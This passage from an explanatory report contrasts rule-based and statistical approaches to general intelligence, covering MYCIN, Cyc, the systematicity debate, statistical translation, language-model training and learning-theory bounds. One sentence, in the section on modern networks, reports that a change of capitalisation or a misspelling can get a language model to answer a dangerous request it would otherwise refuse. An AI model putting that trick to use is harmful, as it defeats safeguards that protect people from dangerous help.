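# Statistical and rule-based approaches to general intelligence, and why some distrust statistical methods

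## Rules, statistics and the structure of a domain

Researchers in artificial intelligence have two broad ways of making a machine do tasks that require intelligence in a person. They can write down what people know about a subject as explicit rules for a program to apply, or they can fit a general method to a great many examples. Both approaches go back to the 1950s, and each has had long periods in favour. Their supporters argue about general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of task. Much of the argument is about whether a machine that predicts well in a subject has captured how that subject works.

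### Rules and learned numbers

A rule-based, or symbolic, system is a program whose knowledge people have written as explicit symbols and rules. *Current AI* (Luger, 2025), a survey of the field, gives a small example for diagnosing cars. If the engine does not turn over and the lights do not come on, the problem is the battery or cables. If the engine does not turn over but the lights do come on, the problem is the starter motor. The program works backwards from a possible diagnosis. It finds a rule that ends in that diagnosis and checks the rule's conditions, either through other rules or by asking the driver. If the driver asks the reason for a question, the program can print the rule it is trying to apply. A mechanic who spots a mistake can replace one rule without changing the rest. The program cannot diagnose a fault for which nobody has written a rule.

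Statistical learning means setting a model's adjustable numbers from data so that the model predicts well. Junk mail makes a good everyday case. The programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, describes spending about six months on software that looked for individual features of spam. Such rules start well: the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of legitimate mail. Graham then turned to a filter that counts how often each word has appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and combines the counts for the words of a new message into a probability. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. (The comparison is a little unfair, since the first figures belong to a one-word rule and not to the whole six months' work.)

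Written rules can also be wrong. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig answers the linguist Noam Chomsky's criticism of statistical models. He checked the school rule "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of English text. After C, IE (as in "science", "society" and "ancient") was almost three times as common as EI. "I before E" alone is right 79.3% of the time, and adding the exception lowers that to 75.3%. But Norvig grants that letter counts, however detailed, offer no concise insight into how spelling works. For that, a model would need to include phonemes, syllables and the languages from which English took its words.

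The structure of a domain is the quantities, parts and laws that produce what people observe in it. For example, a harbour master can predict the next high tide from a long record of earlier ones. The structure behind that record is the pull of the moon and sun on the rotating earth.

A statistical model can have a structure that people chose in advance. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. Newton supplied the form of the equation, but the value of the constant G comes from statistical inference over noisy experiments, which, as Norvig points out, makes the law a trained model. Models differ in how much people fix beforehand and how much they leave to the data. Data determine one number in Newton's law and 175 billion in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

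### The handshake table

Norvig illustrates the difference between these ideas with a small example. When the US Supreme Court convenes, every justice present shakes hands with every other. One way to state the number of handshakes is to list them.

| People | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

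Another is the formula n(n − 1)/2. Each of n people shakes n − 1 hands, and halving the product corrects for counting every handshake twice. The formula matches every entry in the table, and since the court has nine seats, the two give the same answer for any sitting of the present court. If Congress expanded the court to 12 justices, the formula would give 12 × 11/2 = 66, but the table would have no entry for that number.

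Suppose a program has to learn from the table. The crudest learner copies the nearest entry, so for 12 people it answers 36. A second learner draws a straight line through the last two entries, 28 and 36, so it adds 8 handshakes for each extra person and answers 60. A third learner fits a quadratic, a curve whose steps grow by a constant amount, which three entries are enough to determine. The entries 21, 28 and 36 give steps of 7 and 8, so the next steps are 9, 10 and 11, which lead to 45, 55 and 66. The answer of 66 is correct, and the same curve gives the correct answer for any number of people, even though the learner was never given the formula.

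All three methods agree with the entries used to fit them, but they differ in inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Copying assumes that neighbouring cases are alike, the line assumes steady growth, and the quadratic assumes that growth itself increases steadily, as it does for the number of pairs in a room. Every learner needs some such assumption. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that logic alone forces no relationship between the cases a learner has seen and those it has not. The No Free Lunch theorems rule out learning with no bias at all.

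A learned system does not necessarily lack structure. A learner can recover a domain's structure from data if its inductive bias suits the domain, but otherwise it can fit the same data perfectly and still miss the structure.

Neural networks, the main form of statistical learning today, can be accurate within the range of their training data and fail outside it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a small network on one full cycle of a sine wave and tested it on the next cycle. When given only the position along the wave, the network had an error of 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. An identical network given the sine and cosine of the position instead had an error of 0.3% in both. Since the two networks did equally well inside the training range, good results there cannot show whether a network has the right assumption,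 in this case that the wave repeats. The experiment is not evidence that networks find that assumption unaided, because giving a network the sine as an input nearly gives it the answer.

Noise makes the problem worse. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues used two curves, x² and 4ˣ⁻¹. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay close in between, but at x = 10 the first equals 100 and the second 262,144. The team proved that when the gap between two such curves is small enough relative to the noise and the number of observations, no test on data from inside the range can reliably identify which curve produced the data. Observations from just beyond the range make it possible to distinguish them.

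Even the successful quadratic captures less than the reasoning behind the formula, because it expresses the law without representing people or pairs. Norvig mentions the end of a hockey game, when each player shakes hands with everyone on the opposing team. Anyone who understands why the first formula works can see that two teams of 12 will need 12 × 12 = 144 handshakes, but the fitted curve doesn't help with this new problem.

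### Unfamiliar cases and what-if questions

A court of 12 lies outside the range of the table, which makes it an out-of-domain case, one that differs from the training distribution in kind or range. The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases from which a model's training data came. If an app predicts the length of a commute from two years of weekday mornings, its training distribution is those mornings, with their usual mix of rain, roadworks and school holidays. A blizzard worse than any in the record would be out-of-domain, as would a drive in another city.

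Ordinary learning theory sets such cases aside by usually assuming that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a contract. This assumption can fail in more than one way. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, a wet year brings more rainy mornings, but rain slows traffic as much as before. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when a new bridge halves the travel time for the same eight o'clock departure. A larger Supreme Court would be a case of covariate shift. If the justices stopped shaking hands, that would be concept shift, and the formula would fail along with the table until somebody revised it.

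Predicting what an action would bring about raises a different difficulty. Intervening means setting a variable from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of observing its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. A cook who sees a low flame on a working grill can infer that the knob is at low, but can infer nothing about the knob after making the low flame another way, such as by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. The model represents this intervention by replacing the equation that normally determines the flame with "flame = low" and leaving every other equation alone. As a result, the meat comes out rare and the gas level doesn't change. Medical trials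 rely on the same idea when they use a coin flip to decide who gets the drug, so that a patient's education or insurance doesn't decide it.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Suppose the flame was high last night and the meat was well done. One counterfactual is that the meat would have been rare if the flame had been low. In this report, what-if questions are questions about interventions or counterfactuals. It is not obvious that one can answer them from a long record of ordinary barbecues in which low knobs and low flames always went together.

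### From logic programs to language models

Symbolic programs became prominent first. Luger starts their history just before the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist proved theorems in propositional logic, a program at IBM solved school geometry problems, and another, by Arthur Samuel, played checkers. Samuel published his work as "machine learning", so the two traditions were never wholly separate. Not all symbolic work was specialised. Newell and Simon wanted general-purpose problem-solving methods, but by the 1980s expert systems, in which engineers encoded specialists' knowledge by hand, had overtaken them. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from Stanford's long-running AI100 study, describes this as one swing of a pendulum between general methods and built-in knowledge.

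The field shifted again around 1990, when statistical methods spread through research on speech and language, including translation. Norvig switched to them after spending about 14 years trying to make language models work with logical rules. He recalls seeing colleagues make the same switch and nobody make the opposite one. Some of the new work kept a good deal of structure. In the networks that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988, experts typically draw the causal links between events, and probabilities represent how strongly one event bears on another.

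Neural networks predate this turn, with the idea dating from the 1940s. A network consists of many units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Interest and funding dropped after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert demonstrated the limits of an early version, the perceptron. Interest and funding recovered in the 1980s with backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each weight in a many-layered network contributes to its errors. In the 2010s, large datasets and faster processors enabled these networks to outperform hand-tuned methods in one field after another.

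In 2021 the AI100 panel thought that general methods were running into limits and that the dominance of deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, might be ending. The following year OpenAI released ChatGPT. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further with feedback on its answers. Most leading general-purpose systems now use the same underlying design, the transformer, which gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most to the current prediction.

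### How a language model is trained

Training starts with a network with arbitrary weights and a very large body of text. The network receives a stretch of text, such as "she put the kettle on and made a cup of", and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows, "tea", and calculates a loss, which is high if that word received a low probability. The program then uses a procedure called gradient descent to work out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes the changes and moves on to more text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the word that comes next.

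Developers repeat the step over billions or trillions of examples. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) finds the mechanism less surprising than its result, which is that prediction at this scale produces systems that can translate, summarise and hold a general conversation.

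After training a model to predict text, developers tune it on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers, each answer receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In one version, the scores reflect human preferences between answers. In another, used for mathematics and programming, they depend on whether the answer is correct, which a program can often check by comparing a number or running a test. The model is then trained to produce answers that work rather than to predict the next word in existing text. Many recent models also learn in this way to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

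Developers often connect a model to other programs, such as a web browser, a calculator or a proof checker (a rule-based program that verifies each step of a formal proof). The model writes a request, the other program runs, and the model receives the result as more text. A correct answer from such a system may therefore depend on both the model's learned weights and rules that people wrote.

### The dispute

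Supporters of statistical learning hold that general methods, with enough data and computation, can reach general intelligence and will learn whatever structure they need. Those who distrust statistical learning reply that a method can give good results without modelling how its subject works, and that people will have to build in at least some of the structure for the results to extend beyond familiar cases. The two sides disagree about whether good predictors learn the structure of a domain, whether they can answer what-if questions and handle out-of-domain cases, how much general methods can now do, and how much of their success still depends on rules.

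## The case for building in rules

The argument for rules starts from the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the creators of the Logic Theorist, presented in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) states the hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

### Symbols and search

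A symbol, in this sense, is a physical pattern such as a mark on paper or a state of a computer's memory. The system joins symbols into expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. For example, "knight on f3" in a chess program designates a piece if the program's next move depends on where that piece stands. Some expressions designate the system's own processes, which the system can carry out as a computer runs a stored program.

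Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system could show general intelligence if it were organised in the right way. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was the growing list of tasks that symbolic programs could do. Chess programs, for instance, had gone from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they worked on problems and wrote programs to reproduce the steps. They also pointed out that nobody had an equally precise rival hypothesis.

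The last of these points no longer holds, because a large language model is a quite specific alternative. But the hypothesis is harder to refute than it looks, because neural networks usually run on ordinary computers, which come close to meeting the definition of a physical symbol system whatever program they run. Newell and Simon clearly meant something stronger, that intelligence comes from manipulating symbols that stand for things. Whether a trained network does this internally depends on what it has learned.

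They also proposed that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, in which a program generates candidate solutions and tests them, using rules of thumb to decide which to try first. Luger illustrates this with noughts and crosses. Nine first moves, eight replies and so on give 362,880 ways to fill the board. People supplied the symmetry, which reduces the first moves to three: a corner, the middle of a side and the centre. They also supplied the rule of thumb of choosing the square with the most possible winning lines. The program therefore picks the centre and can ignore everything that follows from the other two moves.

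### Dogs chase cats

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought requires symbols with internal structure. They were attacking connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind as a neural network. Their best-known argument is about systematicity, the way the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones.

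1. Anyone who can think "dogs chase cats" can also think "cats chase dogs", and thought is like this in general.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If thoughts consist of parts that combine by general rules, the explanation is easy, because the two thoughts have the same parts and use the same rule.
4. In a neural network, the states that represent thoughts have no such parts, and a network can have one of the two states without the other.
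5. There is no other good explanation of systematicity.
6. So the mind is not, in its general structure, a neural network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a neural network to a traveller who learns a language from a phrase book. The traveller may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. The same problem arises in reasoning. A network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but fail to infer it from "P and Q", or it could draw such inferences only from premises it acquired on a Tuesday.

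Premise 3 needs more than symbols, because a symbol system guarantees systematicity only if its rules are general enough. A grammar that forms sentences from a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase allows both sentences about dogs and cats only because "dogs" and "cats" can each fill either place. A programmer could instead write separate lists of subjects and objects and put "cats" on just one of them. The result would still be a symbol system, but it would have the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn find in networks. They cite evidence that children never treat noun phrases differently according to position, but this fact about children doesn't follow from the use of symbols.

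Premise 5 is the weakest. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider the reply that networks might all happen to be systematic, and they fairly ask what mechanism would make them so. The obvious candidate is learning. They doubt it would be enough, since learning in a network follows the statistics of its experience. But a network whose design permits gaps in systematicity need not have them after training. If nearly every noun in the training text appears as both subject and object, a network may do best by treating nouns alike. Experiments can test whether it does.

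*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents the argument as a dilemma for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a symbol system, they are no alternative to the symbolic theory. The second outcome is a problem for a psychologist who wants to do without symbols, but an engineer would welcome a network that had learned a symbol system from data, because nobody would have had to write it.

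### The reply from modern networks

Researchers soon built networks to meet the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen attempts and finds it generally unclear whether they succeeded. The evidence that networks can succeed is now much better. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks show the abilities that people once took as evidence that the mind uses symbols. A language model can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in its training data. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had syntactic structures found nowhere in its training data, and these sentences were generally grammatical.

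Griffiths and colleagues credit scale and meta-learning as well as network design. Even newer designs have often failed to generalise systematically when trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data. In meta-learning, a network is trained on many small tasks, each with a few examples to learn from and some new ones as a test, and its weights are adjusted so that it does better on the new ones. If the tasks are to sort objects into categories and one feature, such as shape or colour, always decides the answer, the network should learn to rely on that feature for the next category too. Training can therefore produce an inductive bias that symbolic programmers would have built in.

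The team also concedes a good deal. A change of capitalisation or a misspelling can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse, which looks a lot like the piecemeal behaviour that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on amounts like that are much less impressive. (People are imperfect as well. Like language models, they judge the validity of an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion.)

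Griffiths and colleagues emphasise that the successful networks all learned from data generated by symbolic systems, including language, computer code and mathematics. They conclude that symbols may describe the problem a mind has to solve but not the mechanism that solves it. The point is clearest for code and mathematics, which have explicit rules. Treating English as the output of a symbolic system comes closer to assuming what Fodor and Pylyshyn set out to prove. Either way, the reply rebuts the claim that only a symbol system can behave systematically. Rules still have the advantage that their author can know in advance which cases they cover.

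### A chain of rules in MYCIN

That advantage is easiest to see in an actual expert system such as MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help doctors choose drugs for serious infections. Two of its rules, in slightly simplified form, are these:

- **Rule 36:** If the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.
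- **Rule 60:** If the organism is *Bacteroides*, choose from clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) and carbenicillin (0.27).

MYCIN worked backwards, like the program for diagnosing cars. To recommend a drug by Rule 60, it needed the identity of the organism, so it searched for rules that could establish this and found Rule 36. That rule required the stain, the shape and the response to oxygen, which the doctor could supply. If the answers matched, MYCIN concluded that the organism was probably *Bacteroides* and went on to the list of drugs. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives a further rule that excluded clindamycin and erythromycin for a patient with meningitis, which would leave chloramphenicol as the strongest candidate.

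The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When a rule had several conditions, MYCIN used the lowest of their certainty factors. If the doctor was sure of the stain and the shape but rated the response to oxygen 0.8, MYCIN used 0.8 for the conditions together and lowered the conclusion's certainty factor accordingly.

*The Structure of the MYCIN System*, by van Melle, explains that Rule 36 contains a variable, which the program fills with whichever organism it is considering. One rule therefore covers every organism from every patient. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Walid Saba considers this ability to cover every case with one rule essential to intelligence. He compares two machines that work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has the rules for adding and multiplying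 any two numbers, so it can handle every other calculation of this kind and explain its answer. The other has learned from examples and searches its memory for the most similar one. Saba concludes that neural networks will never reason properly, at any scale.

In this comparison, Saba is right about rules but assumes too much about learning. The second machine resembles the learner that copied the nearest entry in the handshake table. The learner that fitted a quadratic to the same table also had only examples, and it got every larger case right. Saba's evidence for "never" is a set of puzzles that GPT-4o and o1 failed, but OpenAI has since replaced both models, and two models' failures could not show that every network will fail.

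A more secure advantage is that people can inspect the rules. Like the car program, MYCIN could show the rule behind a question, and a doctor could keep typing WHY to follow the chain of rules further. In one consultation, the program asked whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. It explained that the answer would help show whether the organism was a contaminant. Asked why that mattered, it replied that this would help determine whether the organism was causing significant disease, which would in turn determine which organisms required treatment. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports that the doctors on the project found such chains easier to follow and criticise than the network of linked facts the team had considered earlier.

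Being able to replace one rule at a time is especially useful in medicine, where new findings keep arriving. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* mentions that doctors generally came to prefer nafcillin to methicillin for staphylococcal infections after reports that methicillin could inflame the kidneys.

But a readable rule may still leave out how its subject works. Rule 36 records that certain laboratory results tend to go with a certain bacterium, and the rule about meningitis includes no reason for excluding the drugs. Shortliffe notes that a conditional probability, the kind of number a statistical program uses, can itself be written as an if-then rule. Much of MYCIN's knowledge consisted of associations that specialists had noticed. With the WHY command, users could see which association the program was using, but not the biology behind it.

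### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN's advice was good. Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), chose ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each. These came from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior doctors and students, and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one author was a program.

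| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 55.5% |
| Hospital resident | 45% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN's prescriptions would also have covered the treatable organism in all ten cases, while the student's would have missed it in three. With only ten cases and a lead of two ratings out of 80 over the best specialist, the result shows that MYCIN performed within the specialists' range but is weak evidence that it was better. MYCIN also worked from written summaries, so people had already examined the patients and decided what to record.

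Even so, the program did not enter routine use. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked specialists about selling it to doctors. Some would have accepted it if somebody kept its knowledge up to date, and others thought it was fit only for experiments because it could not detect its own limits. McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, called such programs brittle because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind, and there is usually no sign when they reach that limit.

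McCarthy's main example is cholera. If a user entered that a patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the untreated diarrhoea long before the course ended. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for death. Entering a bacterium missing from its list, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, produced the reply "unrecognized response".

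These are out-of-domain failures. MYCIN had no training distribution in the statistical sense, but the knowledge its developers had thought to write down played the same role. An unknown bacterium caused a visible failure, which a doctor could deal with. The cholera case was more dangerous because all the terms were familiar and the program produced a confident answer from rules that left out what mattered most.

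### Writing down common sense

The natural remedy is to write more rules, but each one takes work. A medical expert usually stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer translated it into code. Experts found it hard to express their judgement as rules, though some felt that doing so had clarified their thinking. By Shortliffe's count, MYCIN grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 in 1978, all for a narrow part of medicine in which the facts kept changing.

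In 1984, Doug Lenat set out to write down the common sense that such programs lacked. His project, Cyc, aimed to state it explicitly in a logical language called CycL. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a November 2025 feature in Scientific American, gives an example. Suppose Cyc contains the statements that daughters are children, that parents love their children, and that people smile when they see someone they love. An inference program can then conclude that a mother will smile when she sees her daughter, although nobody wrote that down.

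Cyc now has more than 25 million axioms, about 50,000 times as many as MYCIN had rules. Various AI projects have used it, and it helped inspire Google's Knowledge Graph, a store of more than 500 billion facts. Yet after four decades it has not become a generally intelligent system. The number of rules needed is only part of the difficulty, because common-sense rules also have exceptions. Some people do not love their children, and a parent who sees a daughter in intensive care will probably not smile. Each exception needs another rule, which may have exceptions of its own. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who uses symbolic methods where they help, thinks that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

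### Joining rules to networks

Most supporters of rules now want to combine them with learning. They usually propose a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system, in which a network handles perception and language while explicit symbols represent knowledge and support reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the most vocal advocates of this approach, believes the hybrid side is winning the argument. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. Scientific American reports that the vast majority said no, and that most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be needed. The survey reflects what researchers expected in 2025, before many of today's models existed.

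The best argument for hybrids is that they can learn from less data. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who worked with Kaelbling, built a system that answers questions about scenes, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network identifies the objects, and a symbolic program works out the relations between them. According to Mao, a network on its own needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs 70,000 and reaches 92% with only 7,000. But the task suits the method because people already know how to define "behind", and it is much less clear what the symbolic program should contain to judge whether an apology is sincere.

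Hybrids also need a reliable way to translate ordinary language into symbols. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus published a paper on what language models could learn from Cyc. They asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result amazed the Cyc team at first because it looked like correct CycL, but on closer reading they found that it had the date touching the object. An inference program would have taken that mistake as a premise, and valid reasoning would not have corrected it. GPT-3 is now an old model, so the test is little guide to how often a current model would make such errors, but any hybrid of this kind depends on correct translation.

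Marcus describes hybrids as a "very large universe" that researchers have barely explored. This breadth makes the proposal hard to assess. If a language model that writes a short program to do its arithmetic counts as a hybrid, hybrids are already common, and hardly anyone objects to them. Proposals that require people to build knowledge of each subject into the system are more controversial. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that adding hand-made symbolic parts is probably a mistake, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neurosymbolic methods incompatible with the way networks learn. Mao hopes that systems will eventually invent their own symbols and rules, including some people have not thought of. Researchers would then get the benefits of explicit rules without writing them.

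## The case that learning from data is good enough

Supporters of statistical learning doubt that anyone has to find the rules first. In their view, a system is good enough if it makes few errors on the cases that come up, whether or not its designers have a theory of how the task works. Many of their arguments come from work on language, where machine translation is the clearest example of a program doing a task without such a theory.

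### Translation by counting

In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested treating translation as a statistical problem. Researchers soon gave up on the idea for theoretical reasons, but Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, blame the weak computers of the time and the shortage of machine-readable text. Their team at IBM had faster computers and the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law appear in both English and French. The team extracted about three million pairs of sentences from the proceedings by matching sentences by length, and about 99% of the pairs were translations of each other.

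The system translated French into English without a dictionary or a grammar of either language. Its translation model held the probability that each English word would produce each French word, and its language model held the probability that one English word would follow another.

IBM's program had to learn which French and English words correspond from pairs of sentences in which nobody had marked the matching words. It could have counted the matches if they had been marked, but it could not mark them itself without knowing which words correspond. It therefore began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It used these probabilities to estimate how likely each possible matching was within each pair of sentences, counted the matches with more weight on the likelier ones, and used the counts to calculate new probabilities. It repeated these steps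 many times.

A toy example shows why this works. Suppose the only data are "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first "the" has a probability of 1/3 of producing each of the three French words. But "the" occurs alongside "la" twice and alongside "maison" and "fleur" only once each, so after one round its probability of producing "la" rises to 1/2. That makes "the" a less likely source of "maison", which leaves "house" as the better candidate. Over the next two rounds, the probability that "the" produces "la" rises to 0.60 and 0.69, and the probability that "house" produces "maison" goes from 0.50 to 0.57 and 0.64. With enough rounds, both approach 1. (IBM's full model also had probabilities for word order and for the number of French words that each English word produces.)

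On the parliamentary text, the program arrived at these figures:

| English word | Most probable French words |
|---|---|
| the | le (0.610), la (0.178) |
| not | pas (0.469), ne (0.460) |
| hear | bravo (0.992), entendre (0.005) |

The program also learned that "not" usually produces two French words, as in "ne … pas". It matched "hear" with "bravo", though the ordinary French verb is "entendre", because English-speaking members of the parliament show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" while French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" It also learned that about half of all "hears" produce no French word, so "Hear, hear!" becomes a single "Bravo!" A bilingual dictionary might well omit this convention. But a translator using these figures would be less reliable in other settings, such as the opera.

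To translate a French sentence T, the system looked for the English sentence S that was most probable given T. Bayes' theorem gives this probability as

Pr(S | T) = Pr(S) × Pr(T | S) / Pr(T).

Pr(T) is the same for every candidate, so the system could ignore it and look for the highest value of Pr(S) × Pr(T | S). The language model supplies Pr(S), the probability of the English sentence, by multiplying together the probability of each word given the word before it. The translation model supplies Pr(T | S), the probability that this English sentence would produce the French one. Here is how three candidates for "la maison bleue" might compare, with invented numbers:

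| Candidate | Pr(S), per million | Pr(T \| S) | Product, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| the blue house | 40 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| the house blue | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| the blue car | 60 | 0.00001 | 0.0006 |

"The house blue" has a slightly higher translation probability because its words are in the French order, but English speakers hardly ever write "house blue". "The blue car" is good English but has the wrong meaning. The system therefore chooses "the blue house", even though it has no rule that English adjectives come before nouns.

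Brown and colleagues tested the system on 73 French sentences, using a vocabulary of only 1,000 English words. They judged 48% of its translations reasonable, though only 5% matched the official version exactly and 37% were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available." Correcting the output took 776 keystrokes, while typing the official translations from scratch would have taken 1,916. The system was not a usable translator, but it did far better than one might expect from a program that had no rules of grammar and started without any word translations, even for a word as common as "la".

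The team thought linguistic structure was relevant. Their model treated "va", "vais" and "vont", all forms of the French verb for "go", as unrelated words, and it couldn't treat "to go" as a unit that produces "aller". They planned to add word forms and a grammar, and to estimate the grammar's probabilities from parsed sentences.

By 2009, translation models consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases and their translations, according to Halevy, Norvig and Pereira in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. A phrase table can store "to go" and "aller" as a pair without any account of infinitives. Neural networks later replaced these tables, and Google Translate was using deep learning by 2021, according to AI100. A neural translator takes in a whole French sentence and produces the English translation word by word, using learned weights instead of separate tables of correspondences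 and word sequences. Large language models can now also translate.

### How many examples are enough

Learning theory gives a more general reason to trust a method that knows nothing about its subject. Suppose that a learner has to choose from a finite set H of candidate rules, where a rule can be any fixed way of turning inputs into answers. Each candidate has a measured error, the share of the examples it gets wrong, and a true error, the share it would get wrong over all the cases it could ever receive. The danger is that a bad candidate does well on the examples by luck. To guard against this, the learner needs

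n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

examples, where |H| is the number of candidates. With that many, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the measured error is within ε of the true error for every candidate at once.

The proof is short. Testing one candidate on n examples is like tossing a biased coin n times and using the share of heads to estimate the bias. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With |H| candidates, the chance that at least one estimate is that far off is at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

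For example, a spam filter with 20 on/off settings has 2²⁰ possible versions, or about a million. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives ln(41,943,040)/0.005, which is about 3,510 messages. If one version gets 2% of those messages wrong, its true error is below 7%, unless the sample was one of the unlucky 5%. Because |H| is inside a logarithm, doubling the number of versions adds only about 139 messages. Halving ε for a more precise estimate quadruples the number of messages needed.

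The formula would give the same answer for X-rays or irregular verbs as for spam, so people can use it without understanding the domain. However, it doesn't guarantee that any of the candidates is good. If all million filters are useless, testing them on 3,510 messages will reliably reveal this.

The formula also requires far too many examples to be practical for large networks. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters takes up 16 bits, the formula requires about 390 trillion examples. In practice, developers can set some examples aside and test the finished network on them. The formula then has to cover only one candidate, so 738 examples are enough for the same ε and δ, however large the network is. This holds only if the developers haven't already used those examples to choose between networks.

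All of these guarantees assume that the examples and the future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. If spammers change their wording next year, the filter may still work on the new spam, but the guarantee based on this year's 3,510 messages no longer applies. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about this assumption. Supporters of statistical learning think that broad enough training data can bring most future cases inside the training distribution, while those who distrust it think that general intelligence must include handling cases the data did not cover.

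### Judging models by their predictions

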